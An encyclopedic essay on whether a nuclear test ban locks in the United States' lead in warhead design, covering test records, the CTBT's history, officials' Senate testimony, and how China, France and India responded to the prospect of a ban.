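# Nuclear test data as a lasting advantage under a test ban

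## What nuclear tests recorded and how testing came to a halt

A nuclear test is an explosion that releases energy from a nuclear chain reaction, set off to learn how a device behaves. Eight states have carried out just over two thousand since July 1945. The United States conducted 1,030 of them, the last in September 1992, and its surviving measurements, films, samples, designs and reports make up the largest collection of test records. Only North Korea has openly tested in this century. Since hardly any state is adding to its records, officials and analysts have long argued over whether a worldwide halt preserves the American lead in warhead design or whether that lead fades as the records, and the people who made them, grow old.

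### A weapon in two stages

Most modern nuclear weapons work in two stages. In the first, called the primary, ordinary high explosive squeezes a core of fissile metal, usually plutonium, until it starts a chain reaction in which nuclei split and release neutrons that split more nuclei. Energy from the primary then compresses and heats the second stage, or secondary, where light nuclei fuse. The secondary supplies most of the yield, the energy the explosion releases, which physicists express in tons or kilotons of TNT. If the primary releases too little energy, the secondary may hardly burn, so a weapon can lose most of its yield because of a small error about the primary.

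A test ban restricts testing of only these two stages. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a typical modern American weapon has about 6,000 components, and engineers may still test everything outside the nuclear subsystem as often as they like. The argument about test data therefore doesn't apply to fuzes, batteries, detonators and missiles.

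The nuclear part was hard to calculate for two reasons. First, several processes happen at once and affect one another. Metal flows like a liquid, neutrons multiply and radiation carries heat, all within millionths of a second. Second, the equations require data on how materials behave at pressures and temperatures that no laboratory of the testing era could produce in a full-size device. Laboratories could study parts of the problem, but to model the whole, designers wrote weapon codes, computer programs that simulate a nuclear weapon, and checked them against explosions. The National Academy of Sciences describes the codes and computers of that time as "often primitive by modern standards", but designers relied on them constantly because they could never afford to test a design under every condition the military specified. They ran a few tests and used the codes to estimate how the design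 would perform under conditions between and beyond those tested.

### What a test left behind

In a typical underground test, a crew lowered the device down a deep shaft with a tall rack of diagnostic instruments. The explosion destroyed the rack, so every reading had to reach the surface by cable first. Crews then drilled back towards the cavity to collect debris and gas samples, and chemists used the mix of isotopes to work out how much of the fuel had reacted. In open-air tests, researchers filmed the fireball at high speed, among other methods, and estimated the yield from its growth.

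Some tests used the explosion as a source of radiation to record what radiation does to equipment, and they produced data on the bomb only incidentally. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) illustrates one of them, the 1972 test Diamond Sculls. Radiation traveled 2,000 feet down a tapered pipe inside a Nevada mesa to chambers 27 feet across. Fast doors then shut behind it before the flying debris could reach the experiments.

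Instruments mattered so much because the explosion alone reveals little about how a device worked. Analysts can estimate the yield from a seismometer in another country, but they cannot tell from it whether the primary performed as intended or whether two errors in the calculation happened to cancel out. Designers therefore needed to compare the drawings of what they had built, the prediction they had made beforehand, and detailed measurements of what happened. Where prediction and measurement disagreed, the code contained an error, and the measurements helped designers locate it. On this view, a failed test with detailed measurements can be more useful than a successful test without them.

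The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* estimates that the United States would need at least 18 months to set off an underground explosion as a demonstration. An instrumented test of several kilotons could take 36 months or more and cost several hundred million dollars.

The archive has gaps, though, and a thousand tests did not prove by repetition that the warheads in the American stockpile work. The National Academy of Sciences found that most tests served new designs, and that only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to those that entered service. In the last decade of testing the laboratories fired one stockpile weapon a year, but all except two were newly produced, so they revealed almost nothing about ageing. There were always too few tests to measure reliability statistically. Confidence came from inspecting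 the components, from computer codes corrected against test results, and from the judgement of people who had designed devices and watched them succeed or fail.

### Counting the tests

The figure of 1,030 comes from the official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000), which also counts 24 joint tests with Britain, for a total of 1,054. The department sorts detonations rather than tests by purpose, and there were 1,149 detonations because 63 of the tests set off more than one device.

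| Purpose | What the detonations were for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons related | Testing a device intended for a weapon | 891 |
| Weapons effects | Exposing targets, such as military hardware, to an explosion | 100 |
| Safety experiment | Confirming that an accident with the high explosive causes no nuclear explosion | 88 |
| Plowshare | Peaceful uses, such as excavation | 35 |
| Joint US-UK | Tests conducted with Britain | 24 |
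| Vela Uniform | Improving the detection of underground tests | 7 |
| Storage-transportation | Studying how accidents scatter nuclear material | 4 |
| Total | | 1,149 |

Excluding the joint tests, 891 of 1,125 American detonations (79 percent) were mainly for weapon development. The share rises to 87 percent if safety experiments are included. These also bear on design, since a primary must be built so that a fire or stray bullet cannot set off a nuclear explosion. The figures are rough because each detonation is listed only under its primary purpose, and the department notes that several "weapons related" shots also served the Plowshare programme. They still show that most of the archive concerns how bombs work.

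The later edition of the list has 1,026 American tests and 28 joint tests with Britain. The counts changed only because the U.S. Department of Energy moved the four storage-transportation experiments from the American column to the British one. The total stayed at 1,054.

What counts as one test is a matter of convention, so differences of a few tests between countries mean very little. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union defines several underground explosions as a single test if they take place within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometres across. Under this definition, India is usually counted as having conducted three tests, although it exploded one device in 1974 and announced five explosions on two days in May 1998. The American list, by contrast, still counts Huron Landing and Diamond Ace, which went off simultaneously in September 1982, as two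 tests because the government had announced them that way. It also includes safety experiments that, as intended, released no nuclear energy.

The differences that matter here are much larger. The Arms Control Association gives these totals, to which the years of the last tests are added:

| State | Above ground or under water | Underground | Total | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | 1992 |
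| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1998 |

The United States conducted half of the world's nuclear tests, about 23 for every Chinese test and less than one and a half for every Soviet test. Britain and China have the same total, but their positions differ because all 24 of Britain's underground tests were joint tests in Nevada, under a 1958 cooperation agreement with the United States.

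Outsiders could not have compiled such a table for most of the period. Norris and Cochran (1994) report in *United States Nuclear Tests* that the US government kept many of its tests secret until December 1993, when it disclosed 204 of them. Seismologists and others had already detected 111 of those.

### From the first limits to the last American test

The first halt was a moratorium, a declared stop that a state can end when it chooses. President Eisenhower announced it on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain from testing, and the United States began it on 31 October 1958. It lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a huge series. The United States followed within weeks, and in 1962 American laboratories carried out 96 tests, their most in any year.

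In 1963 President Kennedy sought a complete ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did much to end radioactive fallout but little to limit the gathering of data, because tests could continue underground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made an aggressive programme of underground tests a condition of their support, and they got it. By the official yearly totals, 683 of the 1,030 American tests took place from 1964 onwards. These later tests are also more useful today, because many of them had better instruments and bear directly on designs still in service.

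The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments agreed to observe the limit from March 1976, although the treaty entered into force only in December 1990. Designers could no longer fire their largest warheads at full yield and had to infer part of their performance. President Carter tried again for a complete ban between 1977 and 1980, but the attempt collapsed along with relations between the two powers after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

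Testing ended quickly once the Cold War was over. A protest movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had conducted 468 of its tests, pressed the Soviet government into closing the Semipalatinsk site, and in October 1991 the government announced a one-year moratorium. Members of the US Congress responded with a bill for a nine-month moratorium, strict limits on later tests, and a plan for a comprehensive test ban treaty by September 1996. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly but signed it in early October 1992 because it was part of a larger spending law. The last American test, Divider, had taken place on 23 September. Icecap, a joint test with Britain whose tower stood near Divider's crater in Nevada, was almost ready but was never carried out.

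Bush had vowed to get the moratorium lifted, but he lost the election, and President Clinton extended it several times. Clinton at first considered a temporary treaty that would have allowed small explosions. In August 1995 he decided to seek a permanent ban on explosions of any size, and the United States turned to stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains its warheads through inspection, experiments and simulation.

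### A treaty without legal force

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the talks ended in August 1996 without consensus because India opposed the draft. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states, including the United States, signed it on the first day.

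India could still keep the treaty from taking effect after being bypassed in New York, because 44 named states, including India, must all ratify it first. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests within weeks. Both then declared moratoriums. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which required a two-thirds majority. Senators doubted that stockpile stewardship, then only a few years old, could replace testing, and that the unfinished monitoring network could detect cheating. North Korea, which has never signed the treaty, tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

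The treaty nevertheless continues to gain members. Tonga joined in July 2026, bringing the count to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation* by the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification but remains a signatory, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In October 2025 President Trump called for the United States to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that ten months later the UN's disarmament chief was still warning governments not to resume testing.

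National moratoria are the main restraint on testing by the large nuclear powers today. The test ban treaty plays a secondary role, and how much it binds them is disputed. The U.S. Department of Energy calls it "not legally binding" on the United States, which has not ratified it. The Arms Control Association maintains that every signatory has a legal duty not to test, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a state to defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed. The same convention lifts that duty once a state makes clear that it does not intend to join. Washington announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification but has not withdrawn its signature, so whether the duty still applies to the United States is open to argument.

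If the treaty entered into force, member states could demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, which they cannot do now. A government that wanted to test would also have to withdraw first, giving six months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A state can end a moratorium without notice or explanation. Moratoriums are an unreliable way to preserve a lead, because the states that are behind can abandon them whenever they judge that testing would serve them better.

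### Experiments below the line

Work with plutonium continues under the moratoria. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use high explosive to shock or compress nuclear material in an arrangement where any chain reaction dies out by itself. The treaty allows these experiments, and the United States conducts them in tunnels at its Nevada site. In a very-low-yield, or hydronuclear, test, the chain reaction briefly sustains itself and releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The treaty bans these tests. American negotiators insisted on this ban from 1995, and all the main parties to the talks understood the text the same way.

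Physics draws a clear line between permitted and banned experiments, but an observer abroad may be unable to tell which side of it an experiment fell on. The United States, Russia and China all remain active at their old test sites. The United States has accused Russia, and more recently China, of crossing the line, and both deny it. Neutron counters placed next to an experiment could settle the question, but the three governments have not agreed to let each other install them.

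How much a state could gain by cheating depends on the yield and on what it already knows, since a large archive of past tests gives it more to compare a new result with. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences table, reprinted by the Arms Control Association, rates explosions below 10 tons as likely to escape detection and those up to one or two kilotons as possible to hide in some circumstances. At the lowest yields, a state with little test experience could only check, with difficulty, that a device is safe against accidents, while an experienced state could also confirm that a small and simple fission design works. Developing new two-stage weapons takes much larger explosions, which the monitoring network would very probably detect.

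## The view that a test ban preserves the American lead

The lock-in claim is that when one state has tested far more than the others, a halt to all testing keeps it ahead by taking away the others' surest way to catch up. The lead in question is in design, meaning the quality of the warheads a state can build with confidence, not the number it owns. American officials made this argument most fully in 1998 and 1999, when the Clinton administration needed two thirds of a Republican-controlled Senate to approve the CTBT.

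### A freeze at unequal levels

*The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), the record of a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing on 18 March that year, contains the plainest statement of the claim. John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that a ban would leave the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) "effectively frozen at the current levels of weapons development". He said the United States was in a position to "reap maximum security benefits" from such a freeze. Because it had not tested since 1992 and had no military requirement to do so, he saw all the more reason to hold others to the same standard.

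When Senator Carl Levin asked for more detail, Holum listed the American advantages: a thousand tests, hundreds more than any other country had conducted, and the best computers, laboratories and diagnostic equipment. On this account, the United States gained by locking every country, itself included, "into place on the nuclear weapons learning curve". American designers would also stop improving their weapons, but at a more advanced level than designers in other countries.

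The subcommittee's chairman, Thad Cochran, worried that Russia and China had acquired supercomputers that could help them improve their weapons despite a ban. Holum replied that the American stewardship programme was aiming for 100,000 million theoretical operations per second, 14 to 50 times the 2,000 to 7,000 million of the machines under discussion for Russia and China. He predicted that even with the faster machines, the United States could only validate what it had done before and not develop new designs. Russia and China, with slower computers and fewer tests to draw on, were even less likely to develop them.

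Holum probably understated the gap. His American figure comes to 100 billion operations per second, but a machine at Sandia National Laboratories had passed a trillion by 1997, and the programme's goal was 100 trillion, so he seems to have dropped a factor of a thousand. Computing speed was the weaker half of his reply anyway, because fast computers become cheap for everyone within a few years, while the test records that designers need to check a weapon code do not.

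The other worry was cheating. Holum conceded that nobody could be sure of detecting a test with a yield of a few pounds, but argued that such a test would hardly help the country that conducted it. He cited the view of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that even the United States would need an extended series of much larger tests to improve its weapons significantly. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory disputed this argument at the same hearing.

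Holum also applied the argument to states without nuclear weapons. Such a state could build a simple fission bomb without testing, as the United States had done for Hiroshima, but that bomb was so bulky that crews had to load it into the aircraft from a pit. Without tests, the state very likely could not build a two-stage weapon or one small enough for a long-range missile. So in his view the ban would limit newcomers to basic weapons and stop the established powers from advancing further.

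### Albright's case before the vote

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright argued for this view twice on 7 October 1999, six days before the Senate rejected the treaty. In *Senate Shouldn't Delay Passing Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, an article for the *Chicago Tribune*, Albright (1999) wrote that the United States had "much to gain from freezing the picture" because it already had the expertise from more than a thousand tests. In *Testimony of Dr. Madeline Albright, Secretary of State*, Albright (1999) told the Foreign Relations Committee that ratification would help "lock in a technological status quo that protects us without threatening others".

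Albright put more weight than Holum on what each side would give up. She argued that the United States did not need to test, while states that wanted to acquire or modernise nuclear weapons did. The treaty would deny those states the small, advanced warheads that fit on ballistic missiles and are easiest to hide, and the United States would give up only a right it did not intend to use. If the Senate rejected the treaty, other countries could test without limit and without having to cheat.

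Senator Joseph Biden told the same hearing that the treaty was "a decidedly one-sided deal in our favor". Investigators had spent two years looking into whether China had stolen secrets from American weapons laboratories, and Biden argued that China could modernise its arsenal much further by testing than by studying whatever it had stolen. He offered no evidence, but it is a reasonable guess, because a stolen drawing may show how another country built a device but not whether a copy made from different materials by different people will work.

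All three were trying to win votes, and an argument from national advantage was the most likely to persuade senators who distrusted arms control. None of them estimated how large the lead was or how long it would last. Their testimony is good evidence of how the treaty's supporters reasoned, but much weaker evidence that a test ban would preserve the American lead.

### A case against resumed testing

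The claim came back into wide use after President Trump called in October 2025 for testing to resume. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said within days that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, but analysts had already begun arguing against explosive tests. They were defending a moratorium and no longer urging ratification, so they argued that resuming tests would give up the American lead.

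John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Military Times (2025) that by stopping nuclear tests when it did, the United States "locked in an advantage in knowledge that persists to this day".

Most of these analysts thought China would gain the most from new tests. Heather Williams, who directs the nuclear programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said so in CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*. She added that the "asymmetry in test data" had long bothered Chinese officials. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, wrote in *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, published by CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, that China could use new tests to develop lighter and more sophisticated warheads for its missiles. He also wrote that rivals in general would seize the chance to "erode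 the American lead in nuclear weapons knowledge".

The American Security Project's *The U.S. Doesn’t Need to Resume Nuclear Testing* makes the same argument, calling the American records a "treasure-trove" and warning that Russia and China would try to close the gap. Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, added that a country learns less from each further test, so the country that has run the fewest has the most to learn. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists pointed to India and Pakistan, which are not thought to have perfected a two-stage weapon.

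Before Trump's announcement, Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Searchlight New Mexico that resumed testing would be a "huge gift to U.S. adversaries" because it would invite countries with less data to catch up. He also acknowledged that a minority of weapons scientists see some technical value in new tests, which could check parts of the weapon codes that no other experiment can.

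Holum expected that no country, including the United States, could develop new designs under a ban. In the newer version of the argument, Kristensen says that American simulation removes the need to test existing, upgraded or even new weapons. Acton (2025), in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It*, agrees that the United States could design new warheads from its old test data. Spaulding is more cautious and says only that two warheads now in development, the W87-1 and the W93, appear to differ little from tested designs.

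If they are right, the ban benefits the United States even more than Holum promised, because American designers can keep advancing while others cannot. But this version of the argument is also easier to undermine. Kulacki thinks it possible that both American and Chinese laboratories can now develop reliable new warheads without explosions, in which case the ban no longer prevents China from advancing.

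Trump administration officials have drawn on both sides of the argument. Wright boasted on television that American scientists can simulate a nuclear explosion "incredibly accurately" because their predecessors measured the tests of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s in detail. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, told senators in 2025 that the United States had "collected more data than anyone else". Space War reports that he also advised against tests that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

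Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, took the opposite view on 24 March 2026. According to Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States suffers an intolerable disadvantage if it abstains while China and Russia test in secret. Officials were still working out how to carry out Trump's order. The explosion that NNSA (2026) announced in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives and was meant to make small foreign nuclear tests easier to detect.

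### The argument premise by premise

Across these statements, the lock-in claim rests on five premises:

1. Nuclear tests yield knowledge about weapons that a state cannot obtain in any other way.
2. The United States has more of this knowledge than any other state.
3. Simulation keeps the knowledge usable after testing stops.
4. A ban stops rivals from catching up.
5. The resulting design lead is worth having.

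This view assumes that some knowledge of nuclear weapons can come only from tests. That was hard to dispute in the testing era, when no laboratory could reproduce the conditions inside an exploding weapon, but it is less clear now. The National Ignition Facility in California makes hydrogen fuse by focusing more than two million joules of laser energy on a target the size of a pencil eraser, and American scientists use it to check refurbished warheads. In 2013, senior officials at two weapons laboratories told Pifer that stewardship had explained things about nuclear explosions that testing alone had not. Supporters of the ban welcome such results, but the results also weaken the premise, since a rival with similar machines could learn some of the same things. Russia is building a comparable laser, though Williams reports that it is behind schedule and may not work until the end of the decade.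 A narrower and safer premise is that only a full test shows a complete weapon working.

**The size of the American archive.** The number of American tests is not in doubt, but it is a poor guide to how much each test recorded. Pifer offers rare evidence of this. In 1988 he accompanied an American team to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, where their hosts showed them a shaft about three feet wide. A colleague from Nevada remarked that American shafts were usually eight to ten feet wide, which gives them seven to eleven times the cross-section and far more room for instruments above the device. But this was one shaft on one visit, and Soviet engineers may have made up for the lack of space in ways a visitor would not see. The anecdote makes it plausible that the American data are better, but does not establish by how much.

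The claim that simulation can preserve the American lead under a test ban needs evidence from inside the laboratories, because a code that reproduces old tests may not predict what an aged or altered warhead will do. Keeping the data usable is also expensive. Holum expected stewardship to cost $4.5 billion a year for ten years, and the lead he described depended on Congress continuing to pay for it.

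This view assumes that a test ban holds rivals back. That is true only if rivals either obey the ban or gain little by breaking it, and have no good substitute for tests. Acton cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which judged that very-low-yield tests were unlikely to give Russia new strategic capabilities beyond those it had already explored in its own tests, and that it was unclear how China might use such tests. A Hoover Institution analysis sees more risk, citing the same study's finding that these tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its existing stockpile. It adds that China could benefit in the same way. The two readings are compatible. Secret tests at very low yields probably would not produce a new class of weapon, but they could give a rival more confidence in its existing weapons, and such confidence is part of the American lead.

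Rivals could also use espionage, better computers and data from non-nuclear experiments to narrow the gap without nuclear tests, and monitoring stations would not detect any of these.

People who hold this view argue least for its premise that a lead in warhead design is valuable, and some of their other arguments count against it. Spurgeon Keeny, then president of the Arms Control Association, told the 1998 hearing that the United States had a real interest in keeping China from catching up. He also said that the American deterrent was overwhelming, would remain so with far fewer weapons, and could not be strengthened by modifying them. It is not obvious why better Chinese warheads would greatly reduce American security if better American ones would add nothing to it.

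Keeny partly answered this when he warned of new ideas that might destabilise the existing balance. The fuller answer is that a state with a small arsenal may gain more from better designs than a state with a large one. Lighter warheads allow it to put several on one missile, or to use mobile missiles that are harder to destroy. But this argument concerns particular weapons held by particular states, and a general lead in knowledge of weapons physics may matter much less.

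The case against resumed testing also depends on a prediction missing from the list, that other states will hold back if the United States does and will test if it does not. There is some evidence that others would follow an American test. After Trump's post, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia would respond in kind to an American test, and President Putin ordered his ministries to prepare proposals for resuming Russian tests. Acton expects a Chinese test to lead almost inevitably to an Indian one, and an Indian test to a Pakistani one. He adds that rivals might test first, because preparations in Nevada would take a year or more. DiNanno rejects the claim that American restraint holds others back, because he believes that Russia and China are already testing in secret. But if those tests are as small as American officials allege, an American return to full-scale testing would still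 give both countries an excuse to conduct the much larger explosions from which they could learn the most.

### Disarmament abroad, advantage at home

The claim that a test ban locks in the American lead is in tension with how governments had promoted the ban to other countries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. When members met in 1995 to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, many were dissatisfied with how little the nuclear powers had done. The nuclear powers secured the extension partly by agreeing to complete a test ban by the end of 1996. Keeny described an end to testing as the "litmus test" of whether they took their promise seriously.

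At the March 1998 hearing, Levin reminded his colleagues of this bargain and said the United States would lose credibility if it broke its word. A few minutes later he prompted Holum's remark about the learning curve. Senators therefore heard in one exchange that the treaty honoured a commitment to states without nuclear weapons and that it would keep the United States ahead of everyone else.

Bailey, who opposed ratification, told the hearing that the two aims conflicted. She said many states had supported the ban as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons and were now discovering that the nuclear powers intended to maintain their arsenals indefinitely. The better stewardship worked, the less the ban would do for disarmament. Bailey had her own reasons for stressing the conflict, but she was right that it existed. The claim that the ban locks in the American lead holds only if simulation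 works, in which case the weapons will not slowly become unusable, as some had hoped they would.

The two justifications do not strictly contradict each other, because a ban can reduce a common danger and still suit one state best. An arms race can endanger even the state that is winning it, and Holum said that stopping the competition had value for the United States at whatever stage it happened. But foreign governments can read Senate testimony, and those asked to accept a permanent ban for the sake of disarmament could see Albright and Holum recommending it as a way to keep them behind.

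Supporters still choose between the two justifications to suit their audience. With an international conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind, Kimball (2025), Keeny's successor at the Arms Control Association, praised the test ban as one of the most valuable agreements in the history of arms control and disarmament. The articles written to dissuade Trump emphasize the American lead instead.

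China already objects to talks that start from unequal positions. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control negotiations. China has consistently refused to join talks on reducing all three arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. A treaty can narrow a gap in numbers by setting lower limits for the larger arsenals, but the test ban has no comparable provision for a gap in test records.

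## How China, France and India answered the prospect of a ban

Governments with fewer tests than the United States had reached Holum's conclusion, and disliked it, long before he put it to the Senate. A ban that freezes every state where it stands favours those that have already finished testing. The others can hurry to finish before the ban or refuse to join it. China and France hurried, testing while diplomats negotiated the treaty, and both signed it on the day it opened for signature. India, which had set off a single explosion in 1974, refused to sign.

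### A report from a hospital bed

China's weapon designers recognized in 1986, ten years before the test ban treaty opened for signature, that test data would be a lasting advantage under a ban. Ray (2015) reconstructs this history in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, largely from the scientists' biographies and memoirs. Ray's main subject is the Chinese neutron bomb, which kills mostly by radiation rather than blast. The same designers were also trying to shrink China's two-stage warheads, and they combined the two projects because money was short.

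Making a warhead smaller depends heavily on making its primary smaller. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work, compared this to "drawing near a precipice", because it was hard to work out how small a primary could be and still drive the secondary. Between 1982 and 1984 China carried out five tests on these problems. The last, on 19 December 1984, showed that the physics worked, but the device was unsuitable as a weapon.

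China then stopped testing for 30 months. Its leader, Deng Xiaoping, expected ten to fifteen years of peace and was moving money from the armed forces to the civilian economy. The designers' main patron, Defence Minister Zhang Aiping, retired from the party's leading bodies in September 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests that July and was challenging President Reagan to sign a complete ban. The Chinese designers began to worry that the Americans would agree.

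In 1986 the physicist Deng Jiaxian, a former director of China's nuclear weapons academy, was dying of cancer. He called Yu Min and another colleague, Hu Side, to his hospital bed, and together they wrote a report to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. They warned that the other nuclear states could soon run out of reasons to test, and that political pressure for a ban might then succeed. They said China had to speed up its own tests and complete a miniaturised warhead before that happened. They bypassed the bureaucracy, using personal connections to get the report to Deng Xiaoping. The Central Committee approved it and provided the money.

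A large underground test followed on 5 June 1987, presumably to finish a smaller warhead for the DF-5, China's long-range missile. On 29 September 1988 the designers successfully tested a neutron bomb, which China is not known to have deployed. Liu Huaqiu, who had worked on the project, argued in print that year that China did not need the weapon but should master it as a "technology reserve". Testing a weapon that nobody plans to field makes little sense unless the chance to test it may not come again. Ray thinks fear of a ban helped persuade the leadership to test the bomb, though he also sees the test as a hedge against worse times and the natural end of a decade's research.

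China conducted eleven more tests between 1990 and 1996, most likely in order to develop small warheads for the DF-31 land-based missile and the JL-2 submarine-launched missile. It signed the treaty on 24 September 1996. Thirteen of its 45 tests came after the hospital-bed report.

The biographies appeared from 2000 onwards, soon after a committee of the US Congress had accused China of stealing American warhead designs, so the biographers had a motive to stress China's own achievements. Ray inferred the purposes he gives for the later tests. The report's three writers were hardly neutral, since their academy had lost its patron and stood idle at the test site. But they were advising their own leaders in private, before any American official had recommended a ban to the Senate as a way of staying ahead, so the report is better evidence than most of what governments later said in public.

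### "Only a few" more tests

In June 1993 Hu Side, then deputy director of the weapons academy, hosted a delegation of American specialists in Beijing. About 25 Chinese specialists took part, offering mostly personal views. The fullest account of the meeting is *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had sent the Americans and wanted testing to end.

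Chen Xueyin, a senior weapons scientist, told the visitors that a test ban must not become a strategy to "limit other countries and preserve one's own superiority". Li Bin argued that the United States should stop first, whether or not others followed, because it had already tested almost a thousand times. American law then still allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly to improve safety, before a final halt in September 1996. The Chinese participants asked why everyone's timetable should depend on American needs. Christopher Paine, who edited the record, conceded that Li's position was fair but said that it was "not good politics".

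Chen also complained that the United States and Russia would still own about ten times as many warheads as Britain, France or China in 2003, and that a ban would freeze this imbalance. This complaint was weaker, because China could go on building copies of any warhead it had already tested. It holds only for the quality of the warheads, and on that point Chen agreed almost exactly with Holum.

China wanted time for more tests before a ban. Its designers were working on insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely than the ordinary kind to go off in a fire or a crash. It is also less powerful, so a primary that uses it needs a new design and, at least in China's case, new tests. Chen said over lunch that there would be "not very many, only a few". In the formal sessions he and a colleague suggested that China could stop testing by September 1996 if all nuclear powers promised never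 to use nuclear weapons first. The United States never made that promise and China signed anyway, which suggests that the unfinished tests mattered more to China than the pledge.

Shen (1993), a Chinese academic, publicly set out much the same plan in *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响*, an article on how the Clinton administration might affect Chinese testing. He compared three courses. China could insist on its sovereign right to keep testing, which would give designers plenty of time but might make China the scapegoat if the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapsed. It could declare a moratorium and lose what Shen considered extremely valuable years. Or it could plan, publicly or not, to agree to a ban alongside the other powers and stop testing by about 1996. For this last course, he advised designers to drop any tactical weapons still under test, share warheads between land and submarine missiles, finish the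 necessary safety work, and shift towards computer simulation and other methods that need no nuclear explosion. China's conduct over the next three years closely fits this advice, although there is no evidence that officials took it from him.

The government soon said similar things. The Los Angeles Times' *China Plans ‘a Few More’ Nuclear Tests* quotes a senior Foreign Ministry official as saying in October 1994 that China needed a little more testing "just to show that we can do it", so that nobody would try to blackmail it. Other officials in Beijing spoke of closing a technological gap.

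US Defense Secretary William Perry had been in Beijing that week and had discussed exchanging information on computer simulation so that China could do without tests. This was an odd offer if the aim was to preserve an American lead. Perry may have cared more about ending Chinese tests than about staying ahead, or he may have thought that simulation was of limited use to a country with so few tests to check it against. The Chinese official was interested but foresaw a political obstacle, because states without nuclear weapons would regard simulation as another form of proliferation.

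China had conducted 38 tests when the Americans visited in June 1993, and it stopped at 45. The "only a few" further tests therefore numbered seven, all conducted after the last American test.

The resentment continued after the testing ended. In 2002 Kulacki visited the same Beijing institute that had received the delegation in 1993, and heard a scientist with a key role in the test programme lecture his colleagues on the treaty. The speaker said the two superpowers had wanted to stop testing to lock in their advantage over China, and that morality and the environment had nothing to do with it. This is one listener's memory, written down 23 years later, and by 2002 the speaker could have picked up the idea from Albright's testimony. But the speaker's view is consistent with what Chen had said in 1993 and with what Deng, Yu and Hu had feared in 1986. Kulacki adds that China needed its last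 tests to develop a warhead light enough for a road-mobile missile, since its older ones were too big and heavy. China got that warhead, but this doesn't show how good it is compared with American ones.

### France's last series

France had far more test data than China and still wanted more. It had conducted 204 tests when President Mitterrand suspended the programme in April 1992. *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a history by the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, which designs the country's warheads, dates the first preparations for doing without tests to 1991. But in June 1995 Mitterrand's successor, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight explosions in the Pacific. According to the CEA, France considered the series vital before it could rely permanently on simulation.

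France said in 1995 that its scientists needed the explosions to calibrate their computer codes. Wilkie (1995), in *Paris strives to stay in race*, was somewhat sceptical. He thought France had realised too late that a ban was coming, while Britain and the United States were already learning to manage with old test data, and that Chirac was motivated by national independence and "fear of being left behind technically". Suzanna van Moyland of Vertic, a London organisation that studies arms control, told him that eight tests were too many and too expensive for the official explanation to be credible. She suspected that the military would also use them to test two new warheads, one for submarines and one for an air-launched missile.

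France carried out six nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996, amid widespread international protest. Chirac then cancelled the remaining two and told the French on television that the series had secured them a "lasting, reliable and modern defence".

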